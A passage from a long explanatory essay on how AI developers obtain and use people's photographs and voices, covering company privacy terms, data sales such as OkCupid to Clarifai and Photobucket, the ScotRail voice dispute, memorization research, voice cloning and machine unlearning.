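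If the cousin instead used her employer's ChatGPT Enterprise account, OpenAI would not train on the selfie by default, although her employer's administrators could see it. Customers who build OpenAI's models into their own products get the same default. With OpenAI's approval, they can also limit what it stores to monitor abuse, though OpenAI's *Your data* describes a rare exception for images and files. The cousin's friend would therefore be better protected if the cousin uploaded the selfie through her work account than through a personal one, although nobody would have asked the friend in either case.

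### The Stanford comparison

OpenAI's defaults are fairly typical. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main policy as of May 2025, following links to related pages, and opening new accounts to find the notices users see. They coded the documents by hand, drawing mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

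They concluded that all six companies trained on consumers' chats by default, counting a change that Anthropic made that September. Business customers' chats were typically excluded by default. The details were hard to find, since OpenAI alone spread them over at least six documents. Only Microsoft described removing personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. It also described trying to blur faces in uploaded images.

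The evidence is weaker for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its chat window. Anthropic required existing users to choose a setting by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025). King and colleagues class this as opt-out, but requiring users to choose is better than leaving a setting switched on in a menu they may never open.

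The paper contradicts itself on whether companies train on uploaded images. According to its text, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all state that they may do so. According to its summary table, Google does not, Meta does, and the policies of OpenAI and Microsoft are unclear. This makes the paper unreliable on selfies, though it is still useful on chat defaults.

King and colleagues also assume that a company that says it "may" train on chats does so, unless it explicitly rules this out. That is a prudent assumption for a user deciding what to upload. But the researchers studied documents, which can only show that a company has reserved the right to use a photograph, not that it has used one.

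### What the companies' terms now allow

Google applies different rules to photographs and recordings. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) allows Google to train on photos that people upload to its assistant, Gemini, while the Keep Activity setting is on. Google uses audio and live video to improve its services only if the user agrees. In Europe, it relies on the user's consent for these recordings but on its own "legitimate interests" for uploaded photos. This distinction seems hard to justify for faces, since a photograph and a live video can show the same one.

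Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months by default. But if a human reviewer has looked at a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. When Keep Activity is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours.

Anthropic may train on a conversation and its contents if the user has allowed it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. It may also use conversations it has flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. It may keep data from users who allow training for up to five years in de-identified form. Its rule for voices is stricter. *What personal data is collected when using dictation* states that Anthropic deletes dictation audio after transcribing it and does not train on users' voices. OpenAI may train on dictation audio if a consumer has chosen to share it, according to its *Voice Dictation*.

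Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2025), lets account holders opt out of training, but people who use its chatbot, Grok, without logging in cannot opt out in some regions outside the European Union and the United Kingdom.

Meta's rules vary by product. Meta said in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that it had trained image and text models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos. According to its *AI Disclosures* (2024), when a feature creates new pictures of a user, Meta turns the user's photographs into an embedding and deletes the embedding within seconds. It may still use the photographs to evaluate the feature. For its Quest headsets, Meta has staff review stored voice recordings to improve its products, and it changes the pitch before they listen.

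| Company and date of terms | Training on images | Training on voice | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes, by default on personal accounts | Only if the user shares audio | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" or use a temporary chat |
| Google, October 2026 | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Recordings only if the user agrees; transcripts while Keep Activity is on | Turn off Keep Activity or use a temporary chat |
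| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | Yes, for public posts; may evaluate its portrait feature with uploads | Varies by product | Keep posts private; avoid the portrait feature |
| xAI, May 2025 | Yes, unless the user opts out | No separate rule in its consumer FAQ | Turn off "Improve the model" or use Private Chat |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Yes, if the user allows training | No, for dictation | Turn off the training setting or use an incognito chat |

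Companies can change these terms quickly, and the entries for Meta and xAI are the oldest. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic reserve the right to train on material that a user sends with feedback, even after the user has opted out.

### Whether the trends are harvesting schemes

No public evidence shows that any particular model was trained on photographs from the Ghibli, action-figure or caricature trends, or that OpenAI started a trend to get them. OpenAI's terms did permit training on such uploads from personal accounts, and the company says it may do this.

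There is good reason to doubt that the Ghibli trend was a plan to collect faces. OpenAI restricted image generation within days because demand was overloading its processors, which would have limited any such collection. The portraits also advertised ChatGPT to everyone who saw them, so the company had reason to welcome the trend even if it never trained on the selfies.

It is less convincing to argue that developers with billions of scraped images have no use for selfies. It is not known how many of those 700 million images began with an uploaded photograph. If a tenth did, and each came from a different photograph, users would have uploaded 70 million photographs, about a third of the number of samples Chen and colleagues used to train LLaDA-Image. These photographs would also come with the user's instructions and sometimes a reaction to the result, both of which scraped photographs usually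 lack.

The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because outsiders can measure what data leaves a computer but can't check whether the company later deletes it or trains on it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (July 2026) reported that in one test, a coding tool from xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed only 192 kilobytes. Musk promised to delete all the user data the company had received up to that point.

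Still, people who allege a deliberate scheme have so far found no sign of intent. Their concern about the terms is better founded, because a company can train on the pictures it receives whether or not it started the trend. It may not need a trend at all. In 2024 X, formerly Twitter, quietly added a setting that allowed it to train Grok on users' posts. The box was checked by default, according to TechRadar's *X is now using your posts (and more) to train its Grok*.

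### Camera rolls and smart glasses

In October 2025, Facebook introduced a feature that asks for continuing access to a phone's photographs, instead of having the user choose each one to upload. According to MacRumors' *Facebook's New Collage Feature May Use Your Images for AI Training* (2025), after the user opts in once, the feature scans the camera roll, uploads pictures to Meta's servers and suggests collages for occasions such as birthdays and graduations. The suggestions are private, but if the user shares one, Meta uses it for AI training.

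During an earlier test, a Meta spokesperson said the company did not use camera-roll pictures to improve its AI models, according to a Verge report reposted by Storyfa. Both accounts can be true if Meta trains only on what people share. But a user who accepts a birthday collage and posts it for the family may not realize that posting it also lets Meta train on it. The other children at the party and their parents never see the opt-in screen.

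A photograph's protection can also change when the user moves it between products. Google says in its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* that it does not use personal data in Google Photos to train generative models outside that service. But if a user sends one of those photos to Gemini, Google can train on it while Keep Activity is on.

Smart glasses usually record people other than the account holder, because the camera faces away from the wearer. Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* reported that Meta's updated policy covers media that "you or others" share with its AI products, including the AI features on its Ray-Ban glasses. Meta told TechCrunch in 2024 that it could train on pictures that wearers asked its AI to analyze, but not on pictures they simply took. If a wearer asks what breed a dog is, the picture may also show the dog's owner. The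 owner may notice a light on the glasses but cannot tell whether the wearer has sent the picture to the AI.

Other people can also supply information about someone in less visible ways. Meta says it does not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so one member of a family group could make a picture that another member posted available for training. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) found that Facebook's revised policy covers information that people give Meta's AI about other users. PolitiFact reported that if a Facebook user names someone without an account in the caption of a public photo, Meta could train on both the photo and the caption.

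### Consent for the other people in a picture

When the cousin accepts OpenAI's terms, the agreement is between her and OpenAI. Her friend is not a party to it. Posing for a selfie does not authorize the cousin to consent on the friend's behalf, just as dancing at the wedding did not authorize the photographer to consent for those who danced. Even if a court held the cousin to terms she had never read, the friend would still not have accepted them.

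The friend also has no practical way to give or withdraw consent. The training setting and the button that deletes the chat are both in the cousin's account. She has no reason to contact OpenAI unless she learns of the upload, and even then she may have trouble showing the company which picture she means.

Companies know about this problem and mostly make it the user's responsibility. Google tells Gemini users to get permission before using other people's faces or voices. Meta requires people who create pictures of themselves with its portrait feature to promise that the photographs they upload show nobody else. These terms may discourage some careless uploads and let the company hold the user responsible if a friend complains, but they are not evidence that the friend agreed.

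Meta's terms for the feature also include a waiver of claims under the biometric privacy laws of Illinois and Texas. The waiver covers only claims "brought by you or on your behalf," where "you" is the user, so as worded it would not affect a claim the friend brought for herself. In Europe, when a user asks Gemini to do something with other people's personal data, such as summarizing an email from a named contact, Google says it relies on legitimate interests and not on the user's consent. That may turn out to be lawful, but it means Google does not treat the user as having consented for everyone else.

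People often share pictures of their friends, and if everyone in a photograph had to approve every edit, a tourist could not use AI to brighten a street scene or even to remove a stranger from it. This is a good reason to let companies process a picture to make the edit a user asked for, but a much weaker reason to let them train on it, since the edit does not require training. A company could make the edit and leave the picture out of its training data by default.

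A more limited rule would exclude any upload that shows more than one face. A face detector could apply this rule without identifying anybody, but the rule would miss a photograph that showed only the friend. Blurring every face before training would cover that case too, except where the detector missed a face, as happened in CommonPool.

A parent can often give permission that a child cannot. A parent who uploads a picture of a birthday party can perhaps decide for their own child, but not for the guests. King and colleagues found that some companies had special rules for younger users. In May 2025, Microsoft did not train on data from logged-in users under 18, and Google trained on data from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. OpenAI now lets a parent control the training setting on a linked teenager's account. These rules all depend on the account holder's age, so if an adult uploads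 a photograph of a seven-year-old, the adult's setting applies.

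## Data sales, private transfers and paid recordings

When a company passes its users' photographs to another business, those users may have no terms to look up, as someone who uploads a selfie to ChatGPT does. Researchers also lack a public list of links like the one they audited for CommonPool. Most of the evidence about this trade comes from lawsuits, regulators and insiders who talked to reporters. It is patchy and probably overrepresents the deals that went wrong.

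### OkCupid and Clarifai

In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, was looking for training data. He wrote to Maxwell Krohn, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, that he had "just realized that OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this," according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

The fullest account of what followed is the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* that the Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. consumer-protection agency, filed in March 2026. It alleges that OkCupid's founders had all personally invested in Clarifai, and that OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photographs, along with each user's location and demographic data. According to the complaint, OkCupid's president and chief technology officer helped arrange the transfer. Clarifai paid nothing,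 the companies signed no contract, and OkCupid set no limits on how Clarifai could use the photographs.

OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and sister companies, or when the law required it. The company promised to tell users and let them opt out before it shared their information with anyone else. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had no business relationship with the company that received the data, and that it never told its users or let them opt out.

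The New York Times reported on Clarifai's use of the data in 2019. When users asked OkCupid about it, the company said "any implication" that it had released their information to Clarifai was false. The FTC opened an investigation after the article appeared. In May 2022 it went to court to make OkCupid's owner, Match Group, hand over documents, according to Biometric Update. The public learned of the transfer about five years after it happened, and the FTC brought a case almost seven years after that.

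OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations. They agreed to a permanent ban on misrepresenting how they collect, use and share personal data. They must also keep records and report corporate changes for ten years, according to PPC Land. They paid no fine because the FTC has no authority to impose one for the violations it alleged. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that the settlement, unlike many earlier ones, requires neither a privacy program nor notice to the people whose dating photos went to Clarifai.

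The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. On April 7, 2026, Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the photographs. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models it had trained on them and had never shared the data with third parties. Trahan called this a step in the right direction but said the FTC should have demanded more. An FTC spokesperson dismissed the criticism as "completely baseless." Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, and no outsider has reported checking the deletion. The World Privacy Forum noted that in an earlier case, against the photo app Everalbum, the FTC's order itself required the company to delete its models.

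Clarifai's models were for facial recognition. They identified people or estimated traits like age, and did not produce new pictures, so the case is not evidence that anyone trained an image generator on dating profiles. But one email was enough to start a transfer of three million photographs, and a developer of image generators could have obtained the same files the same way.

The FTC's case also depended on OkCupid having broken a promise in its policy. The case would have been much weaker if the policy had allowed sharing with AI developers, so companies that hold old photographs have an incentive to rewrite their terms.

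### Photobucket's old photographs

Photobucket hosted many of the pictures on early social networks such as Myspace and had 70 million users at its peak in the early 2000s. By 2024 only about two million people still used it, but the company still held 13 billion photos and videos. According to Reuters' *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* (2024), Photobucket's chief executive, Ted Leonard, said he was negotiating with several technology companies that wanted to train generative models on these files. He had discussed prices of 5 cents to $1 per photo and more than $1 per video. One prospective buyer wanted over a billion videos, more than Photobucket had.

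Leonard said the company was on solid legal ground because it had changed its terms in October 2023 to give itself an "unrestricted right" to sell any upload for AI training. He also said the income could pay the company's bills and help it keep offering free accounts.

At those prices, the archive would be worth at least $650 million. It holds an average of about 186 files for each of the 70 million users, which would sell for between $9 and $186 if they were all photographs. Few people would sell their teenage pictures to a stranger for $9, but the sum is also too small for most people to hire a lawyer.

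In 2024 Photobucket emailed its former users to ask whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts. *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, explains that users who clicked a link, even the one for deleting an account, first saw new terms, which included consent to extracting biometric information from their photographs. Photobucket claimed the right to sell that information if a user did not opt out within 45 days of July 22, 2024. According to the law firm Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*, the plaintiffs in a class action allege that users could only accept the AI use of their photographs or have them deleted.

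On March 10, 2026, the court in *Pierce v. Photobucket* ruled on whether these people had accepted the new terms, which would send their claims to private arbitration. It did not decide whether Photobucket had broken the law. Pierce, the lead plaintiff, had not logged in since 2014. His original terms treated "continued use" of the site as acceptance of any changes, and the court held that leaving old photographs on a server is not continued use.

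Another plaintiff, Niki Hughes, last logged in no later than 2011 and lost on much the same question. Her terms had advised her to check the website periodically for changes, and she admitted receiving emails about the new terms. The court held that she had accepted the new terms by failing to opt out. Goldman finds no persuasive difference between her situation and Pierce's. A reasonable person seems unlikely to keep checking a website's terms for 13 years after they stopped using it.

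A third plaintiff, Mr. Hughes, never had an account, but Ms. Hughes had uploaded photographs of him. The court held that the arbitration clause did not bind him. If other courts follow this reasoning, a company can't use an uploader's agreement to keep the other people in her pictures out of court, though those people would still need a valid claim.

The ruling allows the plaintiffs to ask for an order against Photobucket but not for damages. The court paused the rest of the case until Ms. Hughes's arbitration ends.

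It is unclear whether Photobucket has sold anything. The company says it has not pursued the AI option, but Courthouse News reported that Pierce was told in emails cited in the lawsuit that his photographs "may have already been sold to unknown third parties" for AI training. The complaint names no buyer, and no developer has publicly said that it trained on the archive.

### What brokers sell and what they promise

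Stock-photo agencies can justify licensing more easily, since their contributors submit pictures to sell them. In the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple all bought access to Shutterstock's library, in deals initially worth $25 million to $50 million each. Freepik, a competitor, licensed most of its 200 million images to two companies.

Other firms assemble collections from many sources. Defined.ai, a broker in Seattle, told Reuters that it licensed data to Google, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. The Japan Times (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were also paying hundreds of video creators for unpublished footage.

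| Material | Reported price | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Freepik's stock images | 2 to 4 cents per image | 2024 |
| Photobucket's user photographs (under discussion) | 5 cents to $1 per photograph | 2024 |
| Images, according to Defined.ai | $1 to $2 each, or $5 to $7 for nudity | 2024 |
| Short videos, according to Defined.ai | $2 to $4 each | 2024 |
| Longer films, according to Defined.ai | $100 to $300 per hour | 2024 |
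| Creators' unpublished footage | $1 to $4 per minute | 2025 |

These prices are old for such a fast-moving market, but they differ about fiftyfold. The 220 million samples behind LLaDA-Image, the open image model, would cost about $4 million to $9 million at Freepik's rate and $220 million to $440 million at Defined.ai's. Consent cannot explain all of this difference, because the pictures and the services differ too. Still, a developer who needs a very large number of images has a strong financial reason to prefer bulk archives.

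Defined.ai markets its data as "ethically sourced." Its chief executive, Daniela Braga, said the company obtains consent from the people whose data it uses, removes identifying information and splits its earnings with its suppliers. She avoided archives like Photobucket's and preferred to buy social media photographs from the influencers who created them. She said she would find platform content "very risky" because a model might generate a picture resembling someone who never approved the use. The worry is reasonable, though Braga has a commercial interest in raising it. Buying from influencers only partly addresses it, since they also post pictures of their friends.

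One of Defined.ai's suppliers, a Brazilian entrepreneur, said he paid the owners of photographs, podcasts and medical data 20% to 30% of each deal. He also bought pictures of surgeries and crime scenes, mainly from medical students and police, for systems that block graphic content. Nurses anonymized the pictures before sale. The money went to whoever supplied the picture, who would normally not be the patient or victim.

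Specialist firms such as Troveo AI and Calliope Networks arrange the sale of creators' footage. The Decoder reports that the contracts forbid AI companies to make digital copies of the creators or use the footage in ways that harm their reputations. A creator can therefore sell her footage for general training without also selling her face as reference input. This arrangement is sensible, but she would have to discover a breach before she could enforce the contract, and anyone else she filmed has no contract.

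There is little evidence about what proof of consent buyers receive. When Reuters asked about data deals, Microsoft and Google pointed to codes of conduct for their suppliers, and Google said it would act against a supplier that broke the rules. So a supplier makes promises to a broker, who makes promises to a developer. Neither Reuters nor The Decoder describes a developer checking a signed release from each person in a picture or recording.

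Removing names protects people in other ways, but it can make consent harder to check. Once a broker deletes a speaker's name from a recording, a developer can match the file to her consent form only if the broker has kept a code that links them. The speaker would need the same code to withdraw her consent. A technical permission record could include the code, as long as every company that handled the recording preserved the record.

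### People paid to record themselves

According to heise online's *For AI training*, the app Neon pays people 15 to 30 cents per minute, up to $30 a day, for recordings of their phone calls, then removes personal details and sells the recordings for AI training. Neon became the second most popular free app in Apple's store eight days after its launch in September 2025. TechCrunch reporters found a security flaw within weeks, but the company was buying calls again by the following March. Aiello (2026), in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?*, describes the participants as consenting parties, which is accurate only if the other person on each call also consents.

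Neon's lower rate, which comes to $9 an hour, can be used to estimate roughly what it would cost to pay for speech instead of scraping it. The 1,772 hours of real speech in the Turkish system Alania-2 would cost about $16,000. The five million hours behind Qwen's speech model would cost about $45 million, roughly the price of one early Shutterstock deal. The true cost would be higher, because phone calls are poor material for a speech generator and somebody has to check and transcribe them. Even so, a large company would find it hard to argue that paying speakers is impossible.

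Consent is not voluntary if a person's job depends on giving it, even if the person is paid. In April 2025 a lawyer for xAI told a group of employees that the company needed their biometric data to train avatars, the animated characters that Grok users could talk to. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* summarizes the Wall Street Journal's report on the meeting, in which employees said they felt "compelled" to take part. One of the avatars was Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion.

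According to The Verge's *xAI used employee biometric data to train Elon Musk's AI girlfriend*, xAI instructed its "AI tutors," employees who help train its models, to sign a release that licensed their faces and voices to the company. The "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free" license let xAI use, copy and distribute a tutor's likeness. It had no end date, and xAI could pass the permission on to other companies. Tutors would earn nothing more however widely xAI used the recordings, though they could still license their faces to others. It is unclear from this wording whether a tutor could withdraw, because a license without an end date may or may not be revocable.

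Particle's *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train 'Ani'*, a summary of the coverage, mentions a later notice that made recording audio or joining video sessions a job requirement. It also notes that xAI denies forcing its staff. The two sides may disagree about the meaning of "forced." A tutor who could refuse only by risking her job had some choice, but not the voluntary choice that the usual tests for consent require.

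In China, performers can rent out their faces for a fixed period. Tang (2026), in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses*, reports that a casting director offered Dai Zongqi 500 yuan (about $70) for a one-year license to use her face in AI-generated short dramas, which she calculated as 42 yuan a month. The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces* reports rates of $15 to $700 on new platforms where producers can browse faces by age, gender and type.

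Dai's offer had an end date, which the xAI release lacked. But lawyers quoted by The Next Web warn that people lose control of their face once it enters such a marketplace. These licenses allow a particular person's face to appear in a finished drama, and there is no public evidence that the platforms also use the faces for general training. The fees suggest what a little-known performer can expect to earn. More than 95% of the 128,000 short dramas released in China in the first quarter of 2026 used AI, so an actor who refuses the fee may find few other parts.

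### The ScotRail announcer

In 2021 Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist, signed a contract and was paid to record scripts for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish company that sells text-to-speech software. She says the company told her the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning. About two years later a friend sent her a link to "Iona," a synthetic Scottish voice on ReadSpeaker's website, and Potter recognized it as her own. In May 2025 she learned that ScotRail, Scotland's publicly owned train operator, had begun using Iona for announcements on its trains, as she told BBC News in *'Stop using my voice'*.

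ReadSpeaker says Potter agreed to this. It told Sky News that it had a "very clear contract" allowing it to use synthesized voices for businesses and organizations (*Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice*, 2025). It also says it has "comprehensively addressed" her concerns with her lawyer several times. According to Brady's *'AI stole my voice'*, Potter acknowledges signing standard terms that gave ReadSpeaker the rights to the recordings. Her lawyer, Mathilde Pavis, says the contract rules out pornography, which suggests that the parties considered at least some later uses.

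Sky News also saw correspondence in which ReadSpeaker appeared to assure Potter's agents that it "would never sell them (the recordings) to anybody else." This may not contradict the contract, because ReadSpeaker could keep the recordings and sell ScotRail only the synthetic voice it had made from them. The company would then have literally kept its word, but a voiceover artist could easily have taken the assurance to mean that no other business would use her voice.

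Potter argues that she could not have consented in 2021 to AI use because the technology did not exist in its current form. This is the weaker part of her case, because she knew that ReadSpeaker made software that reads text aloud and could expect a machine to speak sentences she had never recorded.

Her better argument is about purpose. She told Brady she had understood the work to be for situations where "there couldn't be a voiceover," such as reading a web page to someone who cannot see it. Software of that kind would not have taken work from her, but she could have recorded the train announcements herself, and she offered to. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two American voice actors make a related complaint about old recordings. Whether ReadSpeaker's contract permitted the change depends on its full wording, but a contract can permit a use the speaker did not have in mind when she signed.

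Potter offered to repay her original fee, which she described as "minimal", if ReadSpeaker deleted her data, but the company refused, according to STV News' *Actress says ScotRail's new AI announcer uses her voice data without permission*. In February 2025 her legal team complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator. The office replied that it had no jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker was in Sweden and had no customers using the voice in Britain. ScotRail has since bought the voice, so the second reason no longer holds.

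ScotRail at first said that the dispute was between Potter and ReadSpeaker and that it had no plans to remove Iona. The matter then reached the Scottish Parliament. By August 2025, the government's transport agency had said that ScotRail would change the voice as soon as practicable, according to BBC News' *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*. Claridge (2025), in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*, reported the replacement that December. The new voice is also synthetic, but ScotRail made it from recordings of an employee, Vannessa Sloan, who knew which trains would use her voice.

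ScotRail calls the new system "ethically produced." Russell reports in *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row* that Sloan was one of eight employees who recorded samples for an internal search, and that she then spent 18 sessions in the studio. This looks much closer to a free and informed choice than Potter's experience or that of xAI's tutors. But neither Russell nor Claridge reports what ScotRail paid her for the voice, or whether the trains will keep using it if she leaves the company. ReadSpeaker lost one customer for Iona because of Potter's complaint, but its website still offered Iona for sale when Sloan's voice debuted.

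## What a trained model keeps of a person and what can be removed

A finished speech model runs without the recordings that trained it. If ReadSpeaker had agreed to delete Gayanne Potter's recordings, its synthetic voice Iona could still have been used unless the company deleted the voice too. Deleting Iona would have been fairly simple because it imitates one person. Removing one person from a general model is harder because the model combines small contributions from millions of people and has no separate part for each.

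The effect of a deletion also depends on how the model reproduces someone. It may have memorized a particular picture or recording and generate a near-copy of it. It may have learned to link a name with a look or a sound. Or it may copy the person's likeness from a photograph or voice sample that a user supplies as a reference input, even if the person was never in the training set.

| How the model reproduces someone | What the training set has to contain | What the user supplies | Does leaving the person out prevent it? |
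|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized picture or recording | That item, often in many copies | Often its caption | Yes |
| Link between a name and a likeness | Many items labeled with the name | The name | Usually, unless someone fine-tunes the model |
| Reference input | Other people's faces or voices | A photograph or a few seconds of speech | No |

A film star is exposed to all three. The bride's cousin is less exposed to the first two, because the studio's picture appears on the web only once or twice and its caption does not name her. Reference input is the greater danger for her.

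### Memorized pictures

The best-known evidence of memorization comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Carlini, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 160 million images. They expected the model to copy mainly images that appeared many times in the training set, so they generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated ones, 175 million in all.

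An image generator starts from random noise, so the same caption normally gives a different picture each time. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorized image and compared it with the training set. They counted it as extracted if the typical difference between corresponding pixels,

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2},$$

was at most 0.15, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and each value runs from 0 to 1. By this test they recovered 94 training images. Looking through the top thousand candidates by eye, they found another 13 near-copies and gave a total of 109.

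The researchers extracted about one image for every 3,200 captions, even though they had chosen the captions most likely to work. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject. When prompted with the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, the model generated her Wikipedia portrait with a difference of 0.031. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

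Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. This probably overstates how much duplication matters, because the search concentrated on duplicated images. Nasr and colleagues also tried unusual images. They recovered none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion, but Google's Imagen reproduced three of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training set. Imagen also reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images, a far higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's larger capacity and its longer training on a smaller dataset. A person's picture is therefore less likely to be memorized if it appears online only once, but it still can be.

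Later work has found memorized images without knowing any captions. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) partly covered a picture with noise, had a model remove the noise, and repeated this thousands of times. The picture kept changing until it settled on one scene, which in one case lasted more than 2,000 rounds. Two of these scenes were furnished rooms from online shops, where sellers had pasted different artworks onto the same wall. They also cite earlier experiments in which models copied training images often when trained with captions and much less when trained without them, so duplication cannot be the whole explanation. Their main test again used Stable Diffusion 1.4, now a very old model.

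There is some evidence of memorization in newer systems. *Bob's Confetti* (2025) reports that the song generators Suno and YuE and Google's video generator Veo 3 can regenerate memorized content with high fidelity, in English and Korean. *VidLeaks* (2026) reports that text-to-video models given the same description several times produce more consistent scenes if the matching video was in their training set. This consistency is a statistical trace, and a viewer would not necessarily recognize anyone.

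Neither study estimates how often a current model reproduces a private person. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the 2023 count on a commercial system, because confirming a copy requires the training set. Nasr and colleagues could not show readers the copies they had found in Imagen because its training data was not public.

### A name linked to a face

Nasr and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama. The result plainly showed Obama, but its distance from each of the four nearest training images was above 0.3, twice the limit for an extracted copy. The model had presumably seen many captioned photographs of him and learned what they had in common. A test for copied pictures alone would not count this as memorization. However, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that new recognizable pictures of a person can also harm that person's privacy.

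The number of copied images is therefore a poor measure of how well a model can depict someone. A developer could remove every duplicate from a training set and still produce a model that draws any well-known politician on request. Deleting one photograph of Obama would make little difference, because thousands of others also link his name to his face.

### How a model copies a voice it has never heard

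Voice cloning usually begins with a recording of a few seconds. An encoder, a network trained on many speakers, turns the recording $u$ into a speaker embedding $s = E(u)$, a list of numbers that describe features of the voice such as pitch and timbre. A generator then uses the embedding and a new text $y$ to produce speech $\hat{x} = G(y,s)$, which sounds like the recorded person speaking the new text.

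Some systems don't use a separate embedding. Voicebox, Meta's speech model, treats the sample as part of a longer recording with a gap and fills the gap with the requested words in the same voice. With or without an embedding, the system has learned how voices vary in general and uses the sample to determine which voice to produce, rather than looking the speaker up in a list of known speakers.

Face generators can work the same way. One called Arc2Face passes a photograph through a face-recognition network, which reduces the face to 512 numbers. These numbers replace one word in a fixed prompt for a photo of a person. From that prompt, an image generator based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce images of the face in new poses and lighting.

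*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and Yu, 2026), which contains 14,370 test items from 204 speakers, reports that noisy samples, long texts and deliberate interference can all significantly reduce the quality of a voice clone. Music behind a best man's toast may therefore protect his voice a little, but relying on this would be unwise because an impersonator needs only a few seconds of clean audio from any source.

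### Why leaving someone out of training may not prevent a replica

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether excluding a speaker from the training data stops a model from imitating that speaker. They trained VoiceBox on LibriHeavy, a collection of 50,000 hours of English speech, then retrained it from scratch without ten of the speakers, each of whom had about 20 minutes of recordings.

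Given a sample from one of the ten speakers, the original model produced speech that scored 0.708 for similarity to the real voice. The retrained model, built without their recordings, scored 0.687. Two recordings of different people score about 0.17, so removing the ten speakers from the training data hardly affected cloning. They had contributed less than 0.01% of the recordings, and the model could learn to imitate voices well from the rest.

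A model can also use a person's data without ever producing anything recognizable. Hong and colleagues, who found documents containing personal information in CommonPool, note that a model may not reveal such information even if its training set contains it. The cousin's dance-floor picture is probably such a case. This kind of use can still leave traces. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) finds that fine-tuned speech models behave measurably differently for speakers whose recordings the developer used, especially those with distinctive accents.

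Consent to training and control of outputs are therefore separate protections, and people who object to both the training and the imitation need a remedy for each. A company could get written permission from every speaker in its training set and still sell a tool that clones anybody's voice. It could also block every imitation of the cousin while continuing to train on her photographs.

### Deleting the source, the entry or the model

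A person can ask for their photograph to be deleted from a website, a dataset or a developer's own training set. Deleting it from the website or dataset leaves the copies that people have already downloaded, as with CommonPool and LAION-5B. If the developer deletes it from its training set, the next model won't be trained on it, but none of these deletions changes a model that has already been trained on it.

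The most thorough remedy is to discard the model and train it again without the data. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) notes that developers often cannot do this, because retraining a large model takes a great deal of time and computing power and because they may no longer have the original data. The loss of the original data is awkward for privacy law, since a company that deletes people's photographs promptly after training cannot later remove one of them by retraining on the rest.

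Machine unlearning tries to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term, gives the standard definition of exact unlearning. Let $D$ be the training set and $F$ the data to forget. The unlearning procedure is exact if

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D),F)\big)=\mathcal{L}\big(\text{Train}(D\setminus F)\big)$$

for every $D$ and $F$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution of the resulting models. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, and two runs on the same data give different parameters. The unlearned model therefore has to be one that retraining could have produced, with the same probability.

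Large models rarely meet this standard, so most researchers aim for approximate unlearning. A common version allows a small difference between an unlearned model $U$ and a retrained model $R$. For every set of possible models $S$,

$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in S]+\delta,$$

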